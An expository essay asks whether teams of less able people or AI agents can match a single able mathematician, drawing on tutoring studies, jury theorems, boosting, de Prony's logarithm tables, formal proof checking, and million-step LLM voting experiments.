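A third of a standard deviation is about 35 points on SAT mathematics, judging by Hsu and Schombert's percentiles. If good tutoring raised SAT scores by that much, a student on 565 would reach 600, but an average student, on about 525, would get only halfway there. This is a rough conversion between different tests, and a higher score after tutoring doesn't guarantee more ability to do proofs. Still, it suggests that ordinary tutoring can lift people to 600 more easily if they start near it than if they start far below.

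The larger effects may be more relevant to a team, though. In the 1982 review, tutoring raised scores by 0.84 standard deviations on tests the researchers wrote to match the material taught, compared with 0.27 on broad standardised tests. Someone contributing to one proof needs to understand a few definitions well, which is more like a narrow test than a broad one. Most of these trials also lasted weeks or months, while the claim that someone could never learn analysis covers a whole working life.

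There is little evidence on proofs themselves. *Mastery-based assessment in a proof-based mathematics course* (2025) reports that students in an introductory proof course liked this form of assessment, and calls for longer-term studies.

Even a very large effect would not show that no minimum exists. Good teaching can raise a person's ability above the minimum, or it can lower the minimum by making the material easier to learn, as the idea of a distance between functions does for uniform convergence. Test scores rise in both cases, so these studies can't show which one happened.

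### Ability at the top

Other studies followed people at the top of the ability range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the 1970s, gave the SAT to bright children by the age of 13 and has followed them into middle age. The test was hard enough at that age to distinguish between children who would all have had near-perfect scores at 18.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided more than 2,300 participants, all from the top 1% of ability, into four groups by score. Over 25 years later, the highest group was more likely than the lowest to have doctorates, patents, scientific publications and very high incomes. In a separate group from the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 44% had doctorates, compared with under 2% of the general population, and 15% had at least one patent, compared with about 1%.

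More able children tend to get into better universities, which might explain the difference. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* partly deals with this by comparing people with the same level of degree. Among 1,586 participants, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. How the children were treated may also have mattered. A psychologist quoted by Nature (2016) worries that calling children "gifted" or "ungifted" can undermine their motivation to learn.

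The study's website lists several of these papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified", which refers to a different threshold from Hsu and Schombert's. Many psychologists had believed that extra ability stops mattering above a certain level, often put at an IQ of about 120. The study is strong evidence against that ceiling, but it can't directly test for a floor because it has no participants anywhere near 600-at-18. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) also finds little consistent evidence for the ceiling, but mentions research in which people with below-average reasoning in childhood rarely went on to creative achievement.

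Still, the results make a sharp floor somewhat less plausible. Success keeps getting more common all the way up the ability range, as you would expect if ability raised the odds at every level. If ability only had to reach a minimum, success would become more likely at that level and then level off. The main weakness of this argument is that success here means having at least one patent or publication, and these vary enormously in difficulty. Weaker researchers might never produce the deepest results, and this measure wouldn't show it.

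### From one person to a team

Even if there is a minimum ability below which nobody can pass a course in real analysis, however long they study, a team of people below it would not necessarily fail. An exam requires one person to do everything, while the members of a team can each do the part they are good at.

A team can pass a threshold that its members would almost always miss alone, even if they all have the same strengths. Suppose ten students each have a 20% chance of an A in each of 16 courses. Each student has a 0.7% chance of getting at least eight As, and there is about a 7% chance that any of the ten does. If they could hand in the best of their ten papers in every course, they would get an A about 89% of the time and would almost certainly get at least eight.

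Choosing the best of ten students' papers helps only if the students can tell which paper is best, they don't all make the same mistakes, and each has some chance of an A. If that chance is zero, ten papers are no better than one, and the team has to divide the work so that each member needs to understand only a part. Somebody then has to see how the parts depend on one another, which may be what none of them can do.

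## In theory, when can numbers make up for ability?

### Many independent attempts

Suppose each of a team's n members has a chance p of solving a problem alone. If their attempts are independent and the team adopts the right answer whenever someone finds it, the team fails only if every member fails, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, a team of 300 succeeds 95% of the time. If p is one in a million, the team needs about three million people for the same chance. If p is 0, no team is large enough. So this model has a hard requirement only when p is exactly 0. An employer with a few hundred staff, however, wouldn't notice the difference between 0 and one in a million.

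Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, applied the formula to an experiment that social scientists often cited as proof that groups solve problems better than individuals. In the experiment, 3 of 21 individuals and 3 of 5 groups of four solved a puzzle about ferrying three jealous husbands and their wives across a river. The formula predicts that 46% of groups would succeed, so the groups may have done well simply because each had four chances to include a solver.

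In a similar puzzle about missionaries and cannibals, none of the 21 individuals succeeded but 3 of the 5 groups did. With only 21 people, p could still be above 0. But if a group succeeded only when it included someone who could have solved the puzzle alone, no value of p would give more than about a 2.5% chance of a result that lopsided. This is some evidence that working together helped, though it comes from only five groups and was the most striking result from three puzzles.

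### Pooling different strengths

In Lorge and Solomon's second model, a group can solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone. The problem has two stages, and each person can do both, only the first, only the second, or neither. A group succeeds if it has someone who can do each stage. For the husbands puzzle, they guessed that 15% of people could do both stages, 15% only the first and 15% only the second. With those figures, a group of four has a 61% chance of success, and 60% of the groups observed succeeded. They chose the figures to fit the data, so the match shows only that pooling could explain the result.

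In the two-stage model, a group can also succeed when nobody can solve the whole problem alone. If 15% of people can do only the first stage, 15% only the second and the rest neither, a random group of four succeeds about 20% of the time and a group of twenty about 92% of the time.

More generally, suppose a problem has D parts and each person has an independent chance q of being able to do each part. One person has probability qᴰ of being able to do every part, and a team of n has probability [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]ᴰ. With ten parts and q at 10%, one person's chance is one in ten billion and a team of fifty's is 95%.

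In *Problem Solving*, Carletti, Guarino and colleagues (2020) use the same formula to model a group that needs enough knowledge on each of several topics. They found that a small group's success can change almost abruptly as its members' average ability rises. For example, a team of five facing ten parts succeeds 2% of the time when q is 20% and 90% of the time when q is 60%. A team of fifty would succeed almost every time even with q at 20%.

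Pooling helps much less if the same people are good at everything, because extra members then repeat each other's strengths. Carletti and colleagues also assume perfect communication, so everyone in their simulation leaves a meeting knowing as much about the topic as the best-informed person there. People who believe in hard requirements would probably reject that assumption, since they doubt weaker members can absorb what stronger ones know.

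### When nobody can recognise the answer

The calculations so far assume that the team can always tell a correct proof from a wrong one. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of finding a proof, they will produce about three correct proofs and 297 wrong ones. A team that can't tell them apart and picks one at random has a 1% chance of being right, the same as one person working alone.

A team may also recognize a correct answer only some of the time. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, considers a selector that picks out a correct answer with probability r whenever the team has produced one. The team then succeeds with probability r[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ], which cannot exceed r. If r is 50%, the team of 300 succeeds 48% of the time instead of 95%, and adding another million people would raise that by only two or three percentage points.

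When successes are rare, finding them takes very accurate checking. A checker might accept 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If 1% of the proposed proofs are correct, about 8% of the proofs this checker accepts will be correct. If one in a million is correct, that share falls to about one in 110,000.

More checkers can fix this if their mistakes are independent. When seven such checkers all accept a one-in-a-million proof, there is an 83% chance that it is correct. A correct proof passes all seven 48% of the time, so the team needs only about twice as many attempts. But if the checkers accept correct and wrong proofs equally often, adding more doesn't help. So checking proofs also requires a minimum level of ability, which students who can't unpack "for every" and "there is" may not have for proofs in analysis.

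### Majority voting

A group can also judge an answer by voting. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that a majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. His proof assumes that voters choose between two options, that each is right with the same probability above 50%, and that their errors are independent.

The chance that a majority of 101 voters is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are. If each is right 60% of the time, that is about 98%. If each is right 40% of the time, it is about 2%. The threshold is at 50%, and below it larger groups do worse. (If you knew that the voters were usually wrong, you could do the opposite of what they recommended, but you would need some way of knowing.)

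Voters who are only slightly better than chance could therefore check proofs. Suppose 101 people vote on each of the 300 proposed proofs, and each voter is right 60% of the time, whether the proof is correct or wrong. They would probably accept all three correct proofs and about six wrong ones. A group of 301 voters would probably accept no wrong ones.

When a question has many possible answers, the threshold can be well below 50%, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If 10% of people give the right answer and the others are spread evenly over ninety wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 1% of the vote. But mistakes about the order of "for every" and "there is" aren't spread out like this. Half of Piatek-Jimenez's students ended up making the same one, and a vote among people like them would choose it.

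### Errors that people share

Secret ballots stop voters from influencing each other but don't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists influences that can affect many voters at once, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, and even a hot or noisy room. Students who learned limits from the same misleading diagram are likely to make the same mistake, whether or not they talk to each other.

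Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors in every trial respond to one body of evidence and have no independent access to what happened. If the evidence would mislead most jurors in one case out of ten, a large jury will be wrong in about a tenth of cases, and doubling its size won't help.

Anchan and Sen calculate the effect for a simple kind of dependence, in which all voters share a single judgement with probability ρ (rho) and otherwise judge independently. If each voter is wrong with probability ε, where ε is below 50%, a very large group is still wrong with probability ρε. For voters who are right 60% of the time and share a judgement 20% of the time, this is 8%, so no group of them can be right more than 92% of the time.

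Other kinds of dependence can be much worse. Suppose 70% of questions are slightly misleading, so that each voter has a 49% chance of getting them right, and 30% are easy, with an 86% chance. The average voter is right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's example. But the majority vote of a very large group is wrong on every misleading question, so it is right only 30% of the time. The correlation between any two voters is just 0.12, so a modest measured correlation doesn't guarantee that voting will work.

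The encyclopedia describes a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, that voters are usually right and that their errors are independent. Voters can usually be right on average across questions, but then their errors are correlated because they share evidence and other influences. Holding the evidence and every other common cause fixed can make the errors independent, but then voters will usually be wrong on some questions. A team attempting analysis needs to be right about the few steps that mislead almost everyone, so its average accuracy across all mathematical questions matters little.

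### Boosting

Boosting combines weak rules without relying on their errors happening to be independent. In 1990 the computer scientist Robert Schapire proved that if a learning method can always find a rule slightly better than chance, it can be used to build a rule that is as accurate as you like.

Schapire's construction trains three rules on different examples. The first gets ordinary examples. The second gets a mixture on which the first is right only half the time, so the second has to learn something new. The third gets only examples on which the first two disagree. If each rule has error ε on the examples it was trained on, a majority vote of the three has an error of at most 3ε² − 2ε³. Three independent voters would do equally well, but the construction achieves this through the choice of examples, without requiring independence.

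If ε is 40%, combining three rules brings the error down to 35%. Combining three of these combinations brings it down to 28%, and four more rounds bring it to 20%, 10%, 3% and 0.2%. The six rounds use 729 rules, each wrong 40% of the time.

Boosting works only if the learner does better than chance on every reweighting of the examples, including mixtures made up entirely of cases that earlier rules got wrong. A group of 729 mediocre people could replace one expert this way only if they met the same condition.

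Suppose a team must decide which sequences of functions converge uniformly, but its members can only check pointwise convergence. They do well on an ordinary mix of sequences because the two kinds of convergence often go together. Boosting then gives them more and more sequences like the powers of x, which converge pointwise but not uniformly, and they get these wrong. If someone notices that the limit of the powers has a jump, the team can use jumps as a clue and do better than chance again.

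The next round is harder. The functions nx/(1 + n²x²) on [0, 1] converge to 0 at every x, so the limit has no jump. But each function has a peak of height ½ at x = 1/n, so the convergence isn't uniform. A team that knows only about pointwise convergence and jumps will get every example of this kind wrong. Someone on the team has to notice the moving peak, and noticing it is close to having the concept of uniform convergence already.

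So boosting fails exactly when there is some mixture of cases on which nobody in the team beats a coin toss. Such a mixture may well exist for a concept that nobody has. Boosting also needs examples with the right answers attached, so somebody must already be able to supply those answers. It might let a team of weak learners apply a concept that other people discovered, but it is much less promising as a way to discover a new one.

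### Long chains of steps

A proof can fail because of one bad step. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled production with the same weakness and named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the simplest version, every step of a job has to succeed, and the chance of success is the product of the workers' reliabilities. A job with twenty steps succeeds 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable and 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable.

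Kremer assumed that extra workers can't make up for lower skill within a step. That is reasonable for surgery, but less so for a line of a proof, which several people can attempt or check. The table shows the effect of putting more than one person on each of the twenty steps.

| Who does each step | Chance that a step is right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 90% reliable | 90% | 12% |
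| One person, 99% reliable | 99% | 82% |
| Two people, 90% reliable, who recognise a right answer | 99% | 82% |
| Three people, 90% reliable, who vote | 97.2% | 57% |
| Five people, 90% reliable, who vote | 99.1% | 84% |

So forty people who are 90% reliable can match twenty who are 99% reliable, provided that they make independent mistakes and can recognise a right answer. The number of people needed per step rises slowly as the task gets longer. With five people per step, each 90% reliable, a team would complete a thousand steps 99% of the time. A long proof made of manageable steps therefore has only a soft intelligence requirement. But if nobody on the team has any chance of doing one of the steps, the team has no chance of completing the proof, however many people work on the other steps.

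Under the O-ring model, organisations also have a reason to put their best people together. Replacing a 90% worker with a 99% worker raises a team's chance of success by about 1 percentage point if the other members are all 90% workers, but by about 7 points if they are all 99% workers.

### Can diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that they summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". If the theorem applied to research, an organisation might do better with a varied group of ordinary people than with its most able members.

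Hong and Page treat a problem as a search for the highest point in a landscape. Each problem-solver is a fixed procedure that starts at one point and ends at one at least as high. They assume that every procedure sometimes stops below the highest point, that one procedure is the best on average, and that whenever a procedure stops at a lower point, some other procedure in the pool can find a higher one. Under these assumptions, a large enough group drawn at random from the pool will outperform a group of the same size made up of the best performers.

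The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate these assumptions. If someone in the pool can always improve on any solution short of the best, the whole pool working in turn will always reach the best one. The "best performers" are copies of a single procedure, so they all get stuck in the same places.

Thompson illustrates this with a pool of six. Fifty random draws from the pool will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the top performer. It isn't surprising that the group containing everyone wins, and employers don't face this choice because real applicants aren't copies of one another. Thompson also found an error in the theorem as published, which needs the extra condition that no two points have the same height.

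Hong and Page also ran a simulation without clones. They put 2,000 random heights around a circle and gave each searcher three step sizes between 1 and 20. A searcher looks ahead by each step size in turn and moves whenever the new point is higher. Ten searchers picked at random beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness. Groups chosen for maximum diversity by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random group.

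The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that Thompson's test relied on a poor measure of diversity, and that diversity does explain the result. Thompson's printed lists support this reply. The measure compares step sizes position by position, so a searcher with steps 10, 6, 17 and one with steps 17, 10, 6 count as completely different. On this measure, the ten best searchers score 120 out of a possible 135, and a random ten score 131. But the ten best use only ten different step sizes between them, while the random ten use nineteen of the twenty possible sizes.

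Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues, also in 2019, varied the landscape and found that the advantage of diverse groups depends on how random the landscape is. On smoother landscapes, where a method that works in one place tends to work nearby, groups of the best performers can win. Expertise on a completely random landscape, like the one in Hong and Page's original simulation, is largely luck, so that simulation made it hard to detect the value of expertise.

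Hong and Page's theorem can't refute a hard requirement, whoever is right about diversity. The winning group is so large that it almost certainly includes the best performer. Hong and Page also assume that somebody can always improve on the current position, which believers in hard requirements deny. Their searchers can tell whether each step is an improvement, but people often can't tell whether half a proof will lead anywhere.

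### What communication costs

Large teams have to pass messages, and messages get garbled. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses a hierarchy of voters. Workers at the bottom answer a yes-or-no question, and each manager passes up the majority answer from a few subordinates, level by level to the top. The paper was written with AI agents in mind, but the mathematics also applies to people.

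A person's edge is 0 if they do no better than a coin toss and 1 if they are always right, so someone who is right 55% of the time has an edge of 0.1. The main theorem concerns the factor by which one level of the hierarchy multiplies a small edge. If the factor is above 1, a tall enough hierarchy raises even a tiny edge to a fixed value. If the factor is 1 or less, the edge at the top shrinks towards 0 as the hierarchy gets taller.

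When each manager hears three reports, the factor is γ × [ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ)]. Here γ (gamma) is 1 minus twice the share of messages that arrive reversed, and ρ (rho) is the chance that the three reports reflect a single shared judgement. With perfect messages and independent reports, the factor is 1.5. If 10% of messages arrive reversed, it falls to 1.2, and a tall hierarchy is still right about 94% of the time when its workers are each right 55% of the time. If 20% arrive reversed, the factor is 0.9, and the same hierarchy does no better than a coin toss. Shared judgement also lowers the factor. With 10% of messages reversed, the factor drops to 1 when ρ reaches one half, and a tall hierarchy again does no better than chance.

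Adding people is worthwhile only if it helps more than giving one person more time. In the example above with a factor of 1.2, tripling the number of workers multiplies a small edge by 1.2. If tripling one person's time would multiply their edge by more than that, it is better to give that person the extra time. Liu and colleagues prove that, in any hierarchy of this kind, quadrupling the workers can at most double a small edge. They also prove that a hierarchy never does better than a single coordinator who can read every report, so hierarchies are useful only when there is too much for one coordinator to read.

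Their hierarchy pools opinions on one question and doesn't divide the work, so it can't create an edge if the workers have none. Anchan and Sen model divided work. A single agent working through a long task makes more mistakes as material accumulates. A series of fresh agents avoids this buildup, but each has to start from a summary that may omit something. Anchan and Sen prove that handing over after every step eventually works better than using a single agent if, late in the task, the accumulated material raises the single agent's chance of failing a step by more than the loss from one handoff. If an agent's accuracy doesn't fall as material accumulates, splitting the work never helps.

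Longer shifts can help even when handing over after every step doesn't, because each handoff then reduces failure over several steps. They help if the total extra failure that a fresh agent avoids over its shift exceeds the loss from the handoff.

In their example, a ledger, every transaction adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an error on the next one, and every handoff adds about 2 points to the risk of failure. If h is the risk added by a handoff and a is the extra risk per step, splitting the work starts to help after roughly 2h/a steps, which is 20 here. The exact answer is 22 because the summaries must also be read. The best length for a shift is about √(2h/a), or four to five transactions. In a test on a similar ledger, a small AI model did better with the work split at all three lengths tried, as the theory predicted.

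In the model, splitting a task might lower the ability it requires because a person who would lose track of a long argument may be able to follow five lines of it. But splitting the task can't help a team whose members would fail a step even when fresh. Somebody also has to work out where to divide a proof, whereas a ledger is already divided into transactions.

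## Can people carry out work that none of them understands?

Once someone has divided a task into small enough steps, the people who carry out the steps may not need to understand the task. This is a serious problem for the absolute claim that no team of less able people could ever do the work.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that any calculation a person does by fixed rules with pencil and paper breaks down into tiny steps, such as reading one symbol, writing another and moving to the next square of the paper. A clerk who can do those steps can do any such calculation, given the right rules and enough time and paper. If a genius's thinking is also a calculation of this kind, clerks could reproduce it.

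That "if" used to be easy to reject, because nobody knows exactly what a brain does. But an AI model produces text by adding and multiplying numbers, and AI models have now proved theorems that strong mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Clerks with a copy of the model's numbers could do the same arithmetic by hand and write out the same proofs.

### De Prony's tables

The best-known historical example is a set of mathematical tables from the French Revolution. The new decimal measures changed the units for angles, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge of the national land survey, had to produce new ones, along with the largest table of logarithms ever made. In an 1824 speech, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled that he could not expect to live long enough to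 finish by the usual methods. Then he opened a second-hand copy of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the passage on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way, dividing his workers into three groups.

| Group | Size, according to de Prony | Work | What they had to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 or 5 | Choosing formulas and calculating a few fundamental numbers | Advanced mathematics |
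| Second | 7 or 8 | Turning the formulas into numbers and filling in the top line of each sheet | Mathematical analysis, with long practice in calculating |
| Third | 70 to 80 | Filling in the other 99 lines | Addition and subtraction |

The method of differences let the third group work with only addition and subtraction. A table of cubes, for example, begins 1, 8, 27, 64. The gaps between these numbers are 7, 19 and 37, the gaps between those are 12 and 18, and the gap between those is 6, as it always is for cubes. A clerk who receives the top line "1, 7, 12, 6" can add each number to the one on its left and copy the final 6 to get the next line, "8, 19, 18, 6", and then "27, 37, 24, 6". The first column lists the cubes, so the clerk can produce the table without knowing what a cube is.

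For logarithms, the last difference is only nearly constant, so somebody has to decide how many columns and digits to use. If a clerk treats the fourth difference as constant and it is wrong by one unit in its last digit, the logarithm on the hundredth line will be wrong by nearly 3.8 million units, and even a clerk who added perfectly would never notice.

De Prony said that each clerk did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, and that the third group's methods produced 99% of the 2.3 million numbers. He also said that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence".

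That last claim deserves some suspicion. Jean-Louis Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, used the archives to show that the project was smaller and messier. Eight mathematicians and fifteen calculators produced the first copy in nine months. It contained so many errors that de Prony had everything recalculated, and 45 people spent another two and a half years on the recalculation and corrections. The whole office never had more than 75 staff, apart from students at its school of geography, so it can't have had 70 to 80 clerks in the third group alone. The tables never appeared in print, and Peaucelle accuses de Prony of hiding the failure. De Prony made his remark about intelligence from memory some thirty years later, with no figures to support it.

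Still, the errors were the kind that clerks could fix. Peaucelle found that many affected a single digit, usually because somebody had carried a number wrongly. Another clerk could find such a mistake by redoing the sum, without knowing what a logarithm was.

The English mathematician Charles Babbage thought that a machine could replace the third group. In a chapter called *On the Division of Mental Labour*, he used the tables to argue that the division of labour works "with equal success" for mental operations. The historian Lorraine Daston, in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, thinks the second group deserves more attention, because its members turned difficult formulas into thousands of additions and subtractions. The clerks depended on the dozen or so capable workers in the first two groups, so in the debate about hard requirements they count as assistants.

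### The Chinese room

Could a group of clerks understand something that none of its members understands? The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, raises the same question about a computer. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook, and people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply that the rules prescribe, and passes it back. The replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't know what the questions or the replies mean.

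Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. In the narrow version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, a program may make a computer appear to understand language without giving it any real understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists several replies, starting with the "systems reply". It holds that the man in the room is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

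If a thousand clerks share the job of the man in Searle's Chinese room, defenders of the systems reply should say that the group understands Chinese, and Searle should say that nobody does. Both sides agree that the answers are good. So their dispute affects only the version of the claim about understanding, which already allows that the team could produce a correct result.

An organisation probably cares less about who really understands the work than about whether the group can answer a new question. De Prony's clerks couldn't have done so, because their instructions covered only one kind of table. Searle's room can answer any question, including ones about real analysis, but only because the thought experiment assumes a rulebook that covers everything. Whoever wrote that rulebook presumably knew Chinese, or had a great deal of text by people who did.

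### Checking a proof by rule

Mathematicians can make proofs checkable by clerks by writing them formally. Each line of a formal proof must be an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying one of a short list of rules to earlier lines. For example, if one earlier line is "P" and another is "if P then Q", the next line can be "Q". A checker only has to compare the symbols and doesn't need to know what P and Q stand for.

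Computers usually do this checking. In systems such as Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a program called the kernel checks every inference. The kernel is small enough for people to inspect closely, so they don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Checking a longer proof takes more time but no more ability.

Formal rules even catch the mistake that makes uniform convergence so hard for students. To prove that "there is an N such that for every x" something holds, you have to write down N before introducing x, so the expression for N can't contain x. An attempt to prove that the powers of x converge uniformly on [0, 1] would need an N that depends on x, so a clerk could reject it by finding the letter x in the expression for N. Most of Piatek-Jimenez's six students ended up misreading statements of this form, but all of them could have done the clerk's check.

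Fallible human checkers can accept far more wrong proofs than correct ones, which is one of the main obstacles for a large team of weak members. A formal proof checker removes this obstacle because, barring bugs, it accepts only correct proofs, so the team only has to find one.

But somebody first has to write the theorem and the proof in the proof checker's formal language. Textbook proofs leave out many steps, and the checker will reject a proof with a gap even if any mathematician could fill it. The statement of the theorem is a bigger risk. If the team writes the definition of pointwise convergence when it means uniform convergence, the checker may approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Selden and Selden's students, who struggled to make the logic of informal statements explicit, would often have made this kind of mistake. So formal checking still needs someone who can read the formal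 statement, though it may be only a few lines long even when the proof fills a book.

### A million steps without an error

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the puzzle takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for twenty disks. In 2025, leading AI models that had to write out the whole solution in one go were reliable only up to five or six disks.

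In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate model call for each of the million moves. Each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model had to return the next move and the new positions, which went to the next call.

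For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. Then the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a system without voting has less than one chance in 10⁴⁵⁵ of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Requiring a lead of two votes raises this to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Even if one answer in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would give a 98% chance. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

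These figures assume the errors are independent. To make shared errors less common, Meyerson and colleagues threw away any answer longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or in the wrong format, and asked again. Long answers often came from a model whose reasoning had become confused and repetitive. About one in ten answers above 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand of the shorter ones.

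The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models they compared. The run took over three million calls, with three or more answers per move, and they estimated that choosing this model saved thousands of dollars. Giving each agent only one move also kept the cost down. By their formula, if agents made one error per thousand moves, giving each agent 10,000 moves would multiply the cost by more than ten thousand, because two agents would rarely produce exactly the same long answer.

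The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One move needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that move, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

This is strong evidence that many unreliable workers can reliably carry out a very long procedure, but not that they can devise one, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves. The models often suggest the same strategy when asked, but the puzzle's solution is in many books. Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan" in its summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). The researchers left finding the plan to later work, apart from preliminary trials on multiplication.

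Even with a known plan, the steps have to be easy enough for the workers. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same approach on a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, and also gave the models the best strategy. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini got some of them wrong more than half the time. More votes didn't help, because the model kept making the same mistake. It did better when it worked out eight moves at a time on the difficult steps, because problems in the later moves could then reveal an early mistake.

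So dividing the work as finely as possible isn't always best for a given set of workers. In principle, somebody could have split the difficult moves further, into steps such as finding the gap and looking at the piece beside it. But they would have needed to know which moves were difficult for the model, and these differed between models.

### The rulebook and the number of clerks

People can divide the execution of a known procedure without limit, so the absolute version of the claim is false for any task that has such a procedure. But de Prony's clerks and the models used by Meyerson and colleagues got their procedures from somebody who understood the task. Someone who believes in hard requirements can therefore fall back on the outside-method version, which says the team could not have found the method unaided.

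People could search for a proof without understanding the theorem by writing out every possible string of symbols and checking each one, but there are too many strings for any physically possible number of people to search. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings that are 100 symbols long. A billion billion checks a second for every atom in the observable universe, kept up since the Big Bang, would have covered less than one in 10⁵⁴ of them. Most formal proofs are far longer than 100 symbols.

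Better rules reduce the number enormously. One of the small models that Meyerson and colleagues considered has 3.2 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and needs about two sums per parameter to produce each token. At 1,000 sums a day each, eighty clerks would take more than two hundred years to produce one token. All eight billion people on Earth could produce about 1,250 tokens a day, or roughly a thousand words. With a model a hundred times larger, they would produce about a dozen tokens a day and take over two centuries to produce a million tokens of reasoning.

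It is physically possible for clerks to do the model's arithmetic by hand, though no employer would pay for it. But their rulebook would come from training the model on an enormous amount of human writing. They could in principle do the training by hand too, since it is also arithmetic, but they would still need that writing, including the textbooks on real analysis.

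## Can a team break up a problem that none of its members grasps?

De Prony's clerks and the models that solved the Tower of Hanoi followed a plan somebody else had made. A team with no capable worker would have to make its own plan, so it would need to find a good way to divide a problem that no member understands.

### How much a good plan saves

Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and at each step there are ten things to try, only one of which works. If the team can't tell until the end whether it has gone wrong, it has 10⁵⁰ paths to search. If all eight billion people on Earth tried one path a second, they would need about 3 × 10²² times the age of the universe to try them all.

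Now suppose someone gives the team ten correct goals, each five steps from the last. The final goal is the theorem, and the team can tell when it has reached each one. There are 100,000 paths from one goal to the next, so the team needs at most a million attempts. A hundred people each trying one path a minute would finish in 167 hours, or about a month of ordinary work. As *My decomposition of the alignment problem* puts it, dividing a problem lets its degrees of freedom add up instead of multiply.

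| Goals, including the theorem | Steps from one goal to the next | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 million |
| 5 | 10 | 50 billion |
| 2 | 25 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 50 | 10⁵⁰ |

Whoever chooses the goals may need a lot of ability, even though the people who search between them need very little. If the team has 20 plausible candidates for each of the nine intermediate goals and discovers a bad choice only at the end, it may have to consider 20⁹, or 512 billion, outlines. If it could recognise the right candidate at each stage, it would have to consider at most 180 candidates.

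Judging whether a goal is worth reaching is harder than checking whether you have reached it. Ann was told to find a function within ε/3 of f "at x", and she could do so every time and check that she had. But her goal was useless because it didn't lead to the theorem.

Real proofs are easier to find than this model implies, since a theorem usually has several. But even if two of the ten options worked at every step, only about one path in 10³⁵ would succeed. Judging which options look promising helps much more. Someone who can narrow ten options to two, always keeping the right one, has 2⁵⁰ paths to search. Someone who can only narrow them to three has 3⁵⁰, about 640 million times as many. So a modest difference in judgement could matter more than any number of extra people an employer could hire, even though the requirement is, strictly speaking, soft.

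### Question trees

Paul Christiano has made the best-developed case that people can divide problems they don't grasp. He is an AI safety researcher who wanted to build capable AI systems out of weaker ones that people already trusted. In the essay *Capability amplification* (Christiano 2019, first posted in 2016), he imagines a system that can't answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. But it can give the method for measuring solubility and the amount of each that dissolves in a litre of water, which is 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. Somebody who asks for these facts separately can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

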